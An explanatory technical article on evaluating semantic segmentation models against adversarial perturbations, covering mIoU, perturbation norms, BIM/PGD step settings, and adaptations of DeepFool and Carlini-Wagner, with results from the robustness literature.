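# Measuring the robustness of segmentation models with multi-step gradient attacks: BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

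## What is measured when a segmentation model is attacked

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Two of its main uses are autonomous driving and biomedical image analysis. Like image classifiers, the neural networks that perform segmentation are vulnerable to changes computed to mislead them, which can ruin the output even when they are too small for a person to notice. To measure this vulnerability, researchers alter the images of a test set within a fixed limit, run the model on the altered copies, and compute the same quality score that they use on clean images, usually mean intersection over union (mIoU).

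Measured robustness depends on the attack as well as the model. *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2020) proposed a defence called DDC-AT and reported that one of its models kept an mIoU of 33.8% under a six-step attack. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) reported that longer attacks reduced the mIoU of a DDC-AT model with the same architecture to 0.0%, on the same dataset and at almost the same perturbation limit.

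### One classification per pixel

A segmentation network takes an image with three colour values per pixel and returns K raw scores for each pixel, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns a pixel's logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and the predictions for all pixels form a mask. Training and scoring both compare this mask with the ground truth, a mask that human annotators have drawn for the same image. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over pixels. An image classifier makes only one prediction per image. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) showed in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* how to adapt classifiers to label every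 pixel in a single pass.

Other tasks also require an output at every pixel, such as depth estimation, which predicts distances, and optical flow, which predicts motion between frames. Some attacks work on these tasks too. *CosPGD* (2023) reports experiments on optical flow and image restoration as well as segmentation. But mIoU measures the overlap between predicted and true class regions, and a depth map contains distances rather than classes, so robustness in depth estimation requires a different metric.

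### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time. It divides the correctly labelled pixels of that class by all pixels that carry the class in the prediction, in the ground truth or in both, and mIoU is the average over classes. In the notation of Long and colleagues, n_ij is the number of pixels of true class i that the model labels as j, and t_i is the number of pixels whose true class is i:

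pixel accuracy = Σ_i n_ii / Σ_i t_i

mIoU = (1/K) Σ_i [ n_ii / (t_i + Σ_j n_ji − n_ii) ]

The denominator in the second formula adds the number of true pixels of the class to the number of predicted ones, then subtracts the overlap so that it counts only once. A class's score therefore falls both for pixels the model misses and for pixels it wrongly assigns to the class.

Suppose a street scene has 10,000 pixels: 6,000 of road, 3,800 of building and 200 of a person. The model labels every pixel of the clean image correctly. One attack makes the model label all 200 person pixels as road, and another makes it label 200 road pixels as building.

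| | True pixels | Clean image | Person becomes road | 200 road pixels become building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, road | 6,000 | 100% | 96.8% | 96.7% |
| IoU, building | 3,800 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| IoU, person | 200 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| **mIoU** | | 100% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| **Pixel accuracy** | | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Pixel accuracy cannot tell the two attacks apart. The first costs 34 points of mIoU and the second costs less than three, because mIoU gives the person the same weight as the road. (The example treats one image as the whole test set; evaluators normally pool the pixel counts of all test images before dividing, which can hide the loss of a small object again.)

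Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, set out to hide every pedestrian in street scenes while leaving the rest of the predicted mask unchanged. They hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background, without changing any colour value by more than about 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) rates IoU as more informative than pixel accuracy because IoU takes false alarms into account. Pixel accuracy is also misleadingly high when one class fills most of the images. Long and colleagues count about three quarters of the labelled pixels in the PASCAL VOC training data as background. If that share held in the test images, a model that labelled every pixel "background" would reach 75% accuracy, but its mIoU over the 21 classes would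 be under 4%. A model that misses every object after an attack can therefore still have high pixel accuracy. Robustness papers often report both scores, so it helps to check which one a headline figure refers to.

### The perturbation and its limit

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ added to an image x to make the model's output on x + δ wrong. The sum must still be a valid image, with every colour value inside the permitted range.

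Most robustness evaluations use white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely and can compute gradients through it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model and has to work from substitutes or guesses. White-box results are normally the ones to look at first, because a test of the worst case has no reason to withhold the model from the attacker. Most of the attacks are also untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. Fischer and colleagues' attack on pedestrians was targeted and prescribed a label for every pixel, including those whose labels were meant to stay the same.

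Two definitions of a "small" change are in common use. Under an L-infinity limit of epsilon, no single colour value may change by more than epsilon, though all of them may change by that much at once. An L2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

An epsilon is nearly meaningless without its norm, because the same number allows very different perturbations under L-infinity and L2. A 500 × 500 colour image has 750,000 colour values. If each value changes by 7.65, the perturbation has an L-infinity size of 7.65 but an L2 size of 7.65 × √750,000, or about 6,600. An L2 limit of 7.65 on the same image would allow a change of less than 0.01 per value if the attacker spread it evenly.

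The limit must also be stated with its scale. Image files usually store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most code divides these by 255 and works between 0 and 1. The most common limit in the segmentation literature is 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, about 0.0314, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Xu and colleagues write theirs as 0.03 × 255 = 7.65 steps. The two differ by about a third of a step, and *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) treats them as the same limit. If the scales are mixed up, a limit of 0.03 on images that run from 0 to 255 allows almost no change, while a limit of 8 on images that run from 0 to 1 doesn't restrict the attack.

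*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), an early broad evaluation, tested L-infinity limits from 0.25 to 32 intensity steps. It stopped at 32 because the perturbation was conspicuous at that size, and found that even 0.25 introduced errors in every model tested. An 8-bit image file cannot store a quarter of a step, so perturbations that small exist only as floating-point numbers fed directly into the network. Testing them therefore measures the model's sensitivity more than the threat from doctored image files.

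### Two kinds of attack, and training against them

A fixed-budget attack does as much damage as it can with a perturbation no larger than epsilon. Its result is naturally reported as a score at that limit, which is what most tables print. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that does a chosen amount of damage, for instance getting 99% of pixels wrong, so its result is naturally reported as a distance.

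Adversarial training is the main defence. At each training step, an attack perturbs the current batch of images using the model as it stands at that moment, and the model then updates its weights to do better on the perturbed images. Halmosi and colleagues write the aim as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the ground truth, L for the loss and E for the average over the data, and δ must stay within the limit. The inner maximisation is only an attack and has the same shortcomings, and a model can become robust to the attack it trains on without becoming robust to a better one. Training with an attack of k steps also takes k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, as Croce and colleagues point out, so people tend to use short attacks, such as the three-step attack used by Xu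 and colleagues.

They also filled only half of each batch with attacked images, to protect performance on clean ones. During training, DDC-AT also uses an auxiliary branch of the network to handle the clean pixels whose predicted class changes under attack, while the main branch handles everything else. As the model improves, pixels move back to the main branch, and only that branch remains at test time.

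### The usual datasets and architectures

Three datasets recur in this literature:

- PASCAL VOC 2012 has 20 object classes plus background. Its training set of 1,464 images usually appears in an extended version with 10,582.
- Cityscapes consists of street scenes from car-mounted cameras at 2048 × 1024 pixels, with 19 classes and 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images.
- ADE20K is a harder collection of general scenes: adversarially trained models of one design that score 75.9% clean mIoU on VOC reach only 31.7% there, in Croce and colleagues' experiments.

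The architectures are mostly built on a backbone, a network that first learned to classify whole images:

- PSPNet pools the backbone's features over regions of several sizes, so that each pixel's label can draw on the wider scene.
- DeepLabv3 uses dilated convolutions, filters with gaps between their sampling points, to take in a wide area without losing resolution.
- UPerNet merges features from several depths of the backbone, and often appears with the newer ConvNeXt backbone.

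This test bed has hardly changed. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) still uses PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with VOC and Cityscapes, scored by mIoU. Papers from different years are therefore easier to compare, provided that the perturbation norm, the perturbation limit and the averaging method also match.

### Why segmentation is harder to attack than classification

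An attack on an image classifier has to change only one decision, but an attack on a segmentation model has to change many with the same perturbation, 100,000 or more according to Croce and colleagues. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) states the problem as one constraint per pixel, which comes to more than two million for a full-size Cityscapes image.

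The loss is an average over pixels, so its gradient is an average of per-pixel gradients that may conflict. Each colour value in the image can influence the labels of many pixels around it, so a change that pushes one pixel into a wrong class may return its neighbour to the right one. The standard cross-entropy loss also gives the most weight to pixels that are already badly wrong, so an attack can keep increasing the loss there while thousands of other pixels keep their correct labels. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) say in *TsallisPGD* that attacks carried over directly from classification may need hundreds of iterations as a result.

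Iterations also take more memory and time in segmentation than in classification. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory to compute gradients for one large model on one Cityscapes image. They put a thorough attack at tens or even hundreds of seconds per image for larger segmentation models, compared with a few seconds at most for classifiers. At 100 seconds per image, attacking the 500 Cityscapes validation images takes about 14 hours for one model at one limit, which helps explain why evaluators stop early.

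An unfinished attack on a classifier is easy to spot because the label has not changed. On a segmentation model, it leaves a partly damaged mask and a middling mIoU, which a partly robust model could also produce. According to Matyasko and colleagues, early results of this sort created a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Rony and colleagues provide evidence against this belief with an attack that counts as successful only when at least 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong. On Cityscapes, the perturbations it found were on average smaller than 1/255, a single step of 8-bit colour, for every model they tested.

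## Running BIM: the limit, the step size and the number of iterations

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is the simplest multi-step attack on a segmentation model, and many papers use it or a close variant as their baseline. Its three settings are the limit epsilon (ε), the step size alpha (α) and the iteration count n, which depend on one another. With a poor choice of α or n, the attack can leave a model's mIoU tens of points higher than a better-run attack with the same loss would.

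### One step: FGSM

BIM repeats a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f(x), y))

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, or into 0 where the gradient is exactly zero. FGSM can discard the magnitudes because of the L-infinity limit. If the loss were a linear function of the image, a change δ would raise it by Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient for colour value i. Each δ_i can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the others, so the sum is largest when each δ_i equals ε times the sign of g_i. This is the FGSM step, so FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear loss within this limit. A deep network's loss is roughly linear only over short distances, so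 the gradient at the clean image becomes less reliable for choosing δ as the attack moves further from that image.

### The BIM update

BIM takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, and Xu and colleagues write the same update for segmentation. For images with values from 0 to 255, it runs as follows:

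1. Start from the clean image: x_0 = x.
2. Run the model on the current image x_t, compute the cross-entropy at each of the N labelled pixels, and average: L = (1/N) Σ_i CE(f(x_t)_i, y_i).
3. Backpropagate through the model to the image, which gives the gradient g.
4. Move every colour value by α in the direction of its gradient: x' = x_t + α · sign(g).
5. Clip every value of x' to the range from x − ε to x + ε, and then to the range from 0 to 255. The result is x_{t+1}.
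6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack has made n updates, then score the model on x_n.

Dividing by N in step 2 does not affect the attack, because it does not change the sign of any gradient component. Code that sums the pixel losses therefore produces the same images as code that averages them. The relative weights of the pixels do affect the attack, so later attacks reweight or replace the cross-entropy.

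Pixels without a ground-truth label should be excluded from both the loss and the score, as they are in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which attacks models that compare satellite images from two dates. The paper also accounts for normalisation when it enforces the colour range. Most networks expect images that have had a mean subtracted and then been divided by a standard deviation, often about 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. An evaluator who applies a limit of 0.03 after that division allows a change of only 0.03 × 0.225, or about 1.7 grey levels instead of 7.65.

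Step 2 also assumes that the attacker has the ground truth, which isn't available for the street in front of a moving car. An attacker can use the model's own prediction on the clean image instead, as Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*. In another variant, the attacker picks a target, such as the class with the lowest predicted probability at each pixel, and subtracts the step in line 4 to lower the loss for that target. For a robustness score on an annotated test set, the untargeted attack on the true labels is the natural default.

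### The L2 version

An L2 limit changes only steps 4 and 5. Write δ_t = x_t − x for the perturbation so far.

4. Divide the gradient by its own L2 length and take a step of length α along it: δ' = δ_t + α · g / ‖g‖₂.
5. If the L2 length of δ' exceeds ε, multiply the whole perturbation by ε / ‖δ'‖₂, which brings it back to length ε. Then add it to x and clip to the range from 0 to 255.

The rescaling in step 5 projects the perturbation onto the L2 ball, the set of all perturbations whose L2 norm is at most ε. Clipping to the colour range afterwards never breaks this limit, because it can only move values closer to the clean image. The step is proportional to the gradient, so the values to which the loss is most sensitive change most, whereas the signed step changes all values by the same amount.

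The step size is now an L2 length too, so evaluators can't reuse values chosen for L-infinity. If D is the number of colour values in the image, the L2 size of a perturbation lies between its L-infinity size (when only one value changes) and √D times that size (when all values change by the same magnitude). A 473 × 473 colour image, a common input size for PSPNet, has 671,187 values, so the L2 size can be up to about 819 times the L-infinity size.

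| | Largest L2 size | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity limit of 7.65 | about 6,270 | 7.65 |
| L2 limit of 7.65 | 7.65 | about 0.009 |
| One L-infinity step of 2.55 | about 2,090 | 2.55 |
| One L2 step of 2.55 | 2.55 | about 0.003 |

Every perturbation within an L2 limit of 7.65 is also within an L-infinity limit of 7.65, but the L-infinity limit also allows perturbations with a much larger L2 norm. If someone switches an attack from L-infinity to L2 without changing ε and α, the attack barely changes the image, and the nearly clean mIoU that results can be mistaken for robustness. Whether models seem more robust in one norm than the other also depends on the two limits chosen. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models under attacks in both norms, found them slightly more robust to L2 attacks, but this result reflects its chosen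 limits as much as the models.

### What a random start adds

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for taking a gradient step and then projecting back into the limit, so BIM is one case of it. In robustness papers, PGD often also includes a random start, in which the attack adds a random amount between −ε and +ε to each colour value before the first step. But papers use the name differently. Arnab and colleagues start from the clean image, call their attack Iterative FGSM and note that it corresponds to projected gradient descent. The 2026 study of satellite images lists PGD and I-FGSM as separate attacks with the same ε, α and n.

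Starting from a random point inside the limit may give a usable gradient when the clean image doesn't. If the model is almost certain of its correct labels on the clean image, the gradient there can be tiny or, after rounding, exactly zero, so a signed step is close to noise or doesn't change the image at all. A random start also makes it worthwhile to repeat the attack. BIM from the clean image gives the same result every time, apart from small numerical differences, while PGD can run several times from different points and keep the most damaging result for each image. Evaluators rarely have enough compute for many repeats with large models, and Matyasko and colleagues use a single random start.

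Random starts need more iterations or longer steps than starts from the clean image. A pixel value that starts from the clean image has to move ε to reach either edge of its allowed range, but one that starts at random may begin at one edge and have to move 2ε to reach the other.

### How far n steps can reach

From a clean start, no colour value can end up further from its original than the smaller of n × α and ε. With few iterations the first quantity is the real limit. Gu and colleagues use ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, which is 7.65 and 2.55 grey levels. At those settings the attack has the following reach:

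| Iterations (n) | Furthest any value can move | Changes a value can have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | ±2.55 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 0, ±5.10 |
| 3 | 7.65 | ±2.55, ±7.65 |
| 4 | 7.65 | 0, ±5.10, ±7.65 |

(The last column assumes that the gradient is never exactly zero and that the value is not close to 0 or 255.)

A two-step attack with a stated limit of 7.65 is therefore identical to one with a limit of 5.1. A value can first reach the edge of the allowed range at n = 3, and only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. A value that moves the wrong way for two steps needs five more to reach the opposite edge. If a plot of mIoU against n starts at one or two iterations, the first part of the curve partly reflects a growing effective limit. A steep fall from n = 1 to n = 3, followed by a gentler one, doesn't show that the attack is close to the worst case.

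The last column also shows how coarse the search is. Because ε is exactly three times α, each value can change by only seven possible amounts, however long the attack runs. Each update moves the value by a full 2.55 unless the limit prevents it. Smaller steps give a finer search but need more iterations to cover the same distance.

Evaluators can separate the effects in two ways. They can hold α fixed and start the curve at an n where n × α is well above ε. Or they can shrink α as n grows to keep n × α constant, so every point on the curve has the same reach and differs only in how finely the attack searches.

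### The first large sweeps over epsilon

Arnab and colleagues ran their sweep on eight architectures, none of them adversarially trained. They included PSPNet, DeepLab v2, the older FCN8s and SegNet, and two small networks built for real-time use, E-Net and ICNet. They tested FCN8s and DeepLab v2 with both a VGG-16 backbone, which is a plain chain of layers, and a ResNet-101 backbone, which has residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). They used 346 test images from PASCAL VOC and 500 from Cityscapes, and ran the Cityscapes images at half resolution because some models ran out of memory on the full images.

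They ran FGSM and its iterative version, each both untargeted and aimed at the least likely class. Their main charts show attacked IoU as a share of clean IoU, and their appendix gives the absolute scores. For the iterative attacks they set α to one grey level and took the iteration count from earlier work on classifiers:

n = min(ε + 4, ⌈1.25ε⌉)

The brackets mean rounding up. Bär and colleagues use the same rule but round down, which gives two iterations instead of three at ε = 2 and makes no difference at ε = 8. Either way, n rises with ε. These are the absolute scores under the untargeted attacks, in per cent:

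| ε (grey levels) | n of the iterative attack | PSPNet, VOC: one step / iterative | DeepLab v2 multiscale, VOC: one step / iterative | PSPNet, Cityscapes: one step / iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | – | 75.9 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 66.8 / 66.8 | 66.9 / 66.9 | 58.5 / 58.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 59.0 / 59.0 | 60.9 / 60.9 | 52.9 / 52.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 48.9 / 51.1 | 54.1 / 55.8 | 48.9 / 40.2 |
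| 2 | 3 | 39.8 / 30.8 | 47.9 / 40.9 | 46.0 / 25.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 33.8 / 16.5 | 43.2 / 29.6 | 36.3 / 16.4 |
| 8 | 10 | 29.2 / 7.8 | 39.2 / 20.9 | 16.0 / 8.9 |
| 16 | 20 | 26.7 / 5.2 | 35.7 / 16.3 | 2.8 / 5.7 |
| 32 | 36 | 21.2 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 14.0 | 1.9 / 4.3 |

At limits (ε) of 0.25 and 0.5, BIM takes a single step of size 1, which clipping reduces to ε. This makes it identical to FGSM, and the two attacks' scores match to the decimal. The most quoted finding from this work, that perturbations too small to change an 8-bit image still do damage, therefore comes only from one-step attacks.

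At ε = 1, the iterative attack takes two steps, each as long as the limit. If the gradient for a pixel value changes sign after the first step, the second step returns that value to where it started. This probably explains why, on VOC, two steps did less damage than one for eight of the nine models in the appendix. From ε = 4 upwards, the iterative attack did more damage than the single-step attack on all nine.

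The one-step scores show the effect of a wider limit with n fixed. For PSPNet on VOC, raising the limit from 2 to 8 grey levels lowered the one-step score by 10.6 points. The iterative score fell by 23 points over the same range, but n also rose from 3 to 10, so we can't tell how much of that drop came from the wider limit and how much from the extra iterations.

The result that puzzled Arnab and colleagues most came from Cityscapes, where the one-step attack beat the iterative one on five of the six models at ε = 32. They suspected that some property of the dataset, perhaps its lower variety, made networks trained on it more vulnerable to one-step attacks. The step settings suggest another explanation. The image that FGSM produces lies within the limit, so the iterative attack could have reached it or a more damaging one. But with 36 steps of one grey level and a limit of 32, a value reaches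 the limit only if its gradient hardly ever changes sign. Most values probably stopped well short, so the attack ended before using the full change allowed.

### Which conclusions have lasted

Matyasko and colleagues have now run much longer attacks on similar models. They attacked ordinarily trained PSPNets with the same pixel-averaged cross-entropy, but used 300 iterations, a random start and a step size that adapts during the attack.

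| ε (grey levels) | VOC: Arnab and colleagues, 1 or 2 iterations | VOC: Matyasko and colleagues, 300 iterations | Cityscapes: Arnab and colleagues, 1 or 2 iterations | Cityscapes: Matyasko and colleagues, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 75.9 | 85.9 | 74.4 | 68.6 |
| 0.25 | 66.8 | 22.1 | 58.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 11.2 | 52.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 51.1 | 7.3 | 40.2 | 1.0 |

The comparison isn't controlled. The older models have a ResNet-101 backbone and the newer ones a ResNet-50, the training differs, and Matyasko and colleagues score only the central crop of each image. Still, gaps of 39 to 51 points are too large for those differences alone to explain. On Cityscapes, the long attack at one grey level lowered mIoU further than Arnab and colleagues' one-step attack did at 32 grey levels, so there is little reason to think that one-step attacks are especially suited to that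 dataset.

This undercuts the practical advice in the older work, which recommended networks such as DeepLab v2 for safety-critical uses because of their "inherent robustness". That work acknowledged that no network did well under the strongest iterative attack, but it ranked the networks by scores that were still far from the worst case. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports that typical L-infinity attacks at 8/255 make almost all the segmentation methods it covers fail completely, so the scores no longer separate good designs from bad ones.

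The advantage of residual connections has shrunk in the same way. In the older VOC results at ε = 8, switching from VGG to ResNet gained 12 points for FCN8s and 14 for DeepLab v2 under the one-step attack, but only about 4 and 5.5 points under ten iterations. At almost the same limit, Gu and colleagues brought an FCN8s with a VGG backbone down to 0.7% and ResNet-based DeepLabv3 and PSPNet models down to 3.1% and 5.1%. The ResNet models still did better, but the difference is too small to justify choosing one for a car.

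Gu and colleagues also found that images from iterative attacks on one network can fool another, whereas Arnab and colleagues had found that they seldom do. Images made on the VGG-based FCN8s cut the score of a ResNet-101 PSPNet from 79.1% to 40.3%, and to 20.4% when the attack rescaled the image at random in each iteration. The best iteration count depended on the source model. Images made on the FCN8s showed no loss of transfer even after 10,000 iterations, while those made on a ResNet-50 PSPNet began to transfer less well after about five because they overfitted to that network. The usual advice to run more iterations therefore applies to white-box evaluation, and following it may weaken an attack meant for a different model.

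Arnab and colleagues found that E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was often about as robust as a DilatedNet with more than 500 MB, and concluded that size is a poor guide to robustness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* later supported this conclusion, finding only a weak link between parameter count and mIoU under attack. In its results, Mask2Former is more robust than the much larger InternImage under both norms.

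### Choosing the step size and iteration count now

Recent evaluations differ widely in how long they run:

- The 2026 study of satellite images uses 10 iterations with ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5/255, and describes these settings as a common operating point that it does not claim to be optimal.
- *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses 20 iterations, on the grounds that earlier work had found this sufficient, especially for comparing models with one another.
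- *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* compares five attacks on VOC over a range of 3 to 50 iterations. Its own attack takes mIoU below 3% by the tenth.
- Matyasko and colleagues use 300 for every attack they compare.

Part of the spread in iteration counts reflects different purposes. Twenty iterations are plenty to show that an undefended model collapses at 8/255, but they are a weak basis for saying how much mIoU a defended model keeps, because an unfinished attack inflates the score. The ranking of models can also be wrong if the attack is closer to finished on one model than on another. But each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass, so 300 iterations on the 500 Cityscapes validation images take 150,000 gradient computations for each model and limit, compared with 10,000 for 20 iterations.

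For a fixed step size, α = 2.5ε/n is a reasonable starting point. The steps then total 2.5ε, enough for a pixel value to cross its full allowed range of 2ε with 0.5ε to spare. At ε = 8/255, this gives α = 1/255 for 20 iterations and 0.2/255 for 100. The satellite study's settings also give a total of 2.5ε. The older rule for n gives a total of only 1.25ε at limits of 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, and slightly less at 32.

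No fixed α suits the whole run, because long steps make faster progress early on and short ones are better for the final adjustments. Matyasko and colleagues therefore take their step sizes from APGD, a version of PGD that detects when progress has stalled and adapts the step. They also use a technique from Croce and colleagues that runs the early iterations under a wider limit and then tightens it. An evaluator without these tools can run BIM at two or three values of α and keep the most damaging result for each image. Keeping the most damaging version of the image in each run, rather than the last one, also helps because the loss can fall from one step to the next when α is large.

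Doubling n, halving α and running the attack again is the basic test of whether n was large enough. If mIoU drops noticeably, the first run was too short. If mIoU doesn't change, the result shows only that more iterations no longer help this attack with this loss. On an adversarially trained UPerNet on VOC at 12/255, 300 iterations left 23.2% mIoU with cross-entropy but 9.7% with the best alternative loss.

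A report of a result should state all of these choices. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* includes the norm, the limit and the number of iterations in the name of its score. The report should also give the starting point and the step size α, because without α a reader cannot tell whether a short attack was able to reach its stated limit.

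## Adapting DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner to a whole map of labels

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks, so unlike BIM they need no limit on the perturbation's size, and their result is a distance. Researchers designed both for image classifiers, and both algorithms rely on there being only one label to change. To use them on a segmentation model, an evaluator also has to decide how many labels must change for the attack to count as a success.

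### DeepFool: a step to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define a classifier's robustness at an image as the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. If the logits were linear functions of the image, the boundary between two classes would be flat, and a short formula would give the shortest route to it. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest boundary, and then recomputes everything from there. For an image that the model originally labels y, one iteration runs as follows:

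1. For every other class k, compute the margin m_k = z_y − z_k, where z is a logit, and the gradient difference w_k = ∇z_k − ∇z_y.
2. Estimate the distance to the boundary with class k as m_k / ‖w_k‖₂, and choose the class with the smallest distance.
3. Add the step r = (m_k / ‖w_k‖₂²) · w_k for that class.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new image.

The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push it across.

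Suppose an image has only two colour values, and the nearest class has a margin of 2 and a gradient difference of (3, 4). The gradient difference has length 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away. The step is 2/25 × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), which reduces the margin to zero, since 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. The overshoot increases the step's length to 0.408. A class with a margin of only 1 and a gradient difference of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, would have its boundary farther away, at a distance of 1.0, so the runner-up class is not always the easiest to reach.

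For L-infinity, the distance becomes m_k / ‖w_k‖₁, where ‖w_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_k. Every colour value moves by this distance, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in w_k. In the example, the largest change drops from 0.32 to 2/7, or about 0.286, while the L2 length rises from 0.400 to 0.404.

On two ImageNet classifiers, DeepFool's perturbations were on average about 13 and 25 times shorter than those from FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about which classifier is more robust. But DeepFool is greedy, and they do not claim that it finds the shortest possible perturbation, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

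### Carlini-Wagner: distance plus a weighted hinge

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn the same search into one function that gradient descent can minimise. It adds a penalty for failing to change the label to the squared length of the perturbation:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

Here m is the margin the attack still has to close. Carlini and Wagner aim at a chosen class, so their m is the highest other logit minus the target's logit. For an untargeted attack, m is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. When κ is 0, the penalty is a hinge that shrinks with the margin until the label changes and is zero from then on.

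The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to distance. In the two-value example, the minimum for a small c is at δ = (c/2) · (3, 4), which reduces the margin by 12.5c. If c is below 0.16, the reduction is less than 2 and the label does not change. At c = 0.16 the minimum is (0.24, 0.32), the same as the DeepFool step, and it stays there for any larger c because the hinge is flat beyond the boundary. On a real network, a large c is harmful because the first gradient steps reduce the margin by the quickest route, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. They compared seven penalties, using 20 rounds of binary search over c with 10,000 iterations each, and cross-entropy performed worst.

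The attack uses a change of variables to keep every colour value between 0 and 1. It optimises a variable v instead of δ and sets x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the image needs no clipping. Clipping can interfere with optimisers such as Adam, which carry information over from earlier steps.

The confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by κ. In the example, κ = 1 raises the length of the perturbation from 0.4 to 0.6. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 to measure distance and higher values to make images that also fool a second model.

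The L-infinity version needs a different distance term. The L-infinity norm equals the single largest change, so its gradient affects only that colour value, even when another change is almost as large. Gradient descent then shrinks the largest change while the second largest grows, and the two keep alternating as the largest. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a sum, over all colour values, of the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth each time the attack keeps every change below it. The search ends when the attack can no longer do this. The attack starts with a very low value of c and doubles it after each failure.

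On an ImageNet classifier, the average L2 perturbation was 0.32 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.91 for DeepFool. Carlini-Wagner had less of an advantage in L-infinity. On the small CIFAR-10 images, when each attack could use the easiest target class, BIM with a search over epsilon needed a slightly smaller perturbation than Carlini-Wagner (0.0078 against 0.0092). Most of the segmentation literature measures robustness in L-infinity, so it has less reason to expect Carlini-Wagner to beat a well-run BIM.

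### When an attack on a label map has succeeded

Both attacks check for success by asking whether the label has changed. For a label map, the rule could require any pixel to be wrong, a stated percentage of pixels, or all of them. In the street scene used earlier, with 6,000 road pixels, 3,800 building pixels and 200 person pixels, all correct before the attack, the rules allow these scores:

| Rule for success | Pixels that must be wrong | Highest pixel accuracy left | Highest mIoU left |
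|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel | 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 99% of pixels | 9,900 | 1% | 16.7% |
| All pixels | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

DeepFool stops at the first changed label, which leaves mIoU almost intact. The distance it reports is for the pixel whose label is easiest to change, often one on the edge of an object, so it is a poor measure of robustness across the rest of the mask. The any-pixel rule is even less informative if success means disagreeing with the ground truth. Rony and colleagues measured 96.4% pixel accuracy for an ordinary DeepLabV3+ on clean Cityscapes images, so nearly every image already contains a wrong pixel, and for those images the smallest successful perturbation is zero.

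Requiring every pixel to be wrong is too strict, because a single correctly classified pixel among two million makes the whole attack count as a failure. Rony and colleagues note that attacks rarely meet this rule on a dataset like Cityscapes, even after hundreds of iterations. They instead require 99% of the labelled pixels to be wrong. They call this threshold arbitrary, but argue that an attack that meets such a strict rule with a tiny perturbation is clearly effective.

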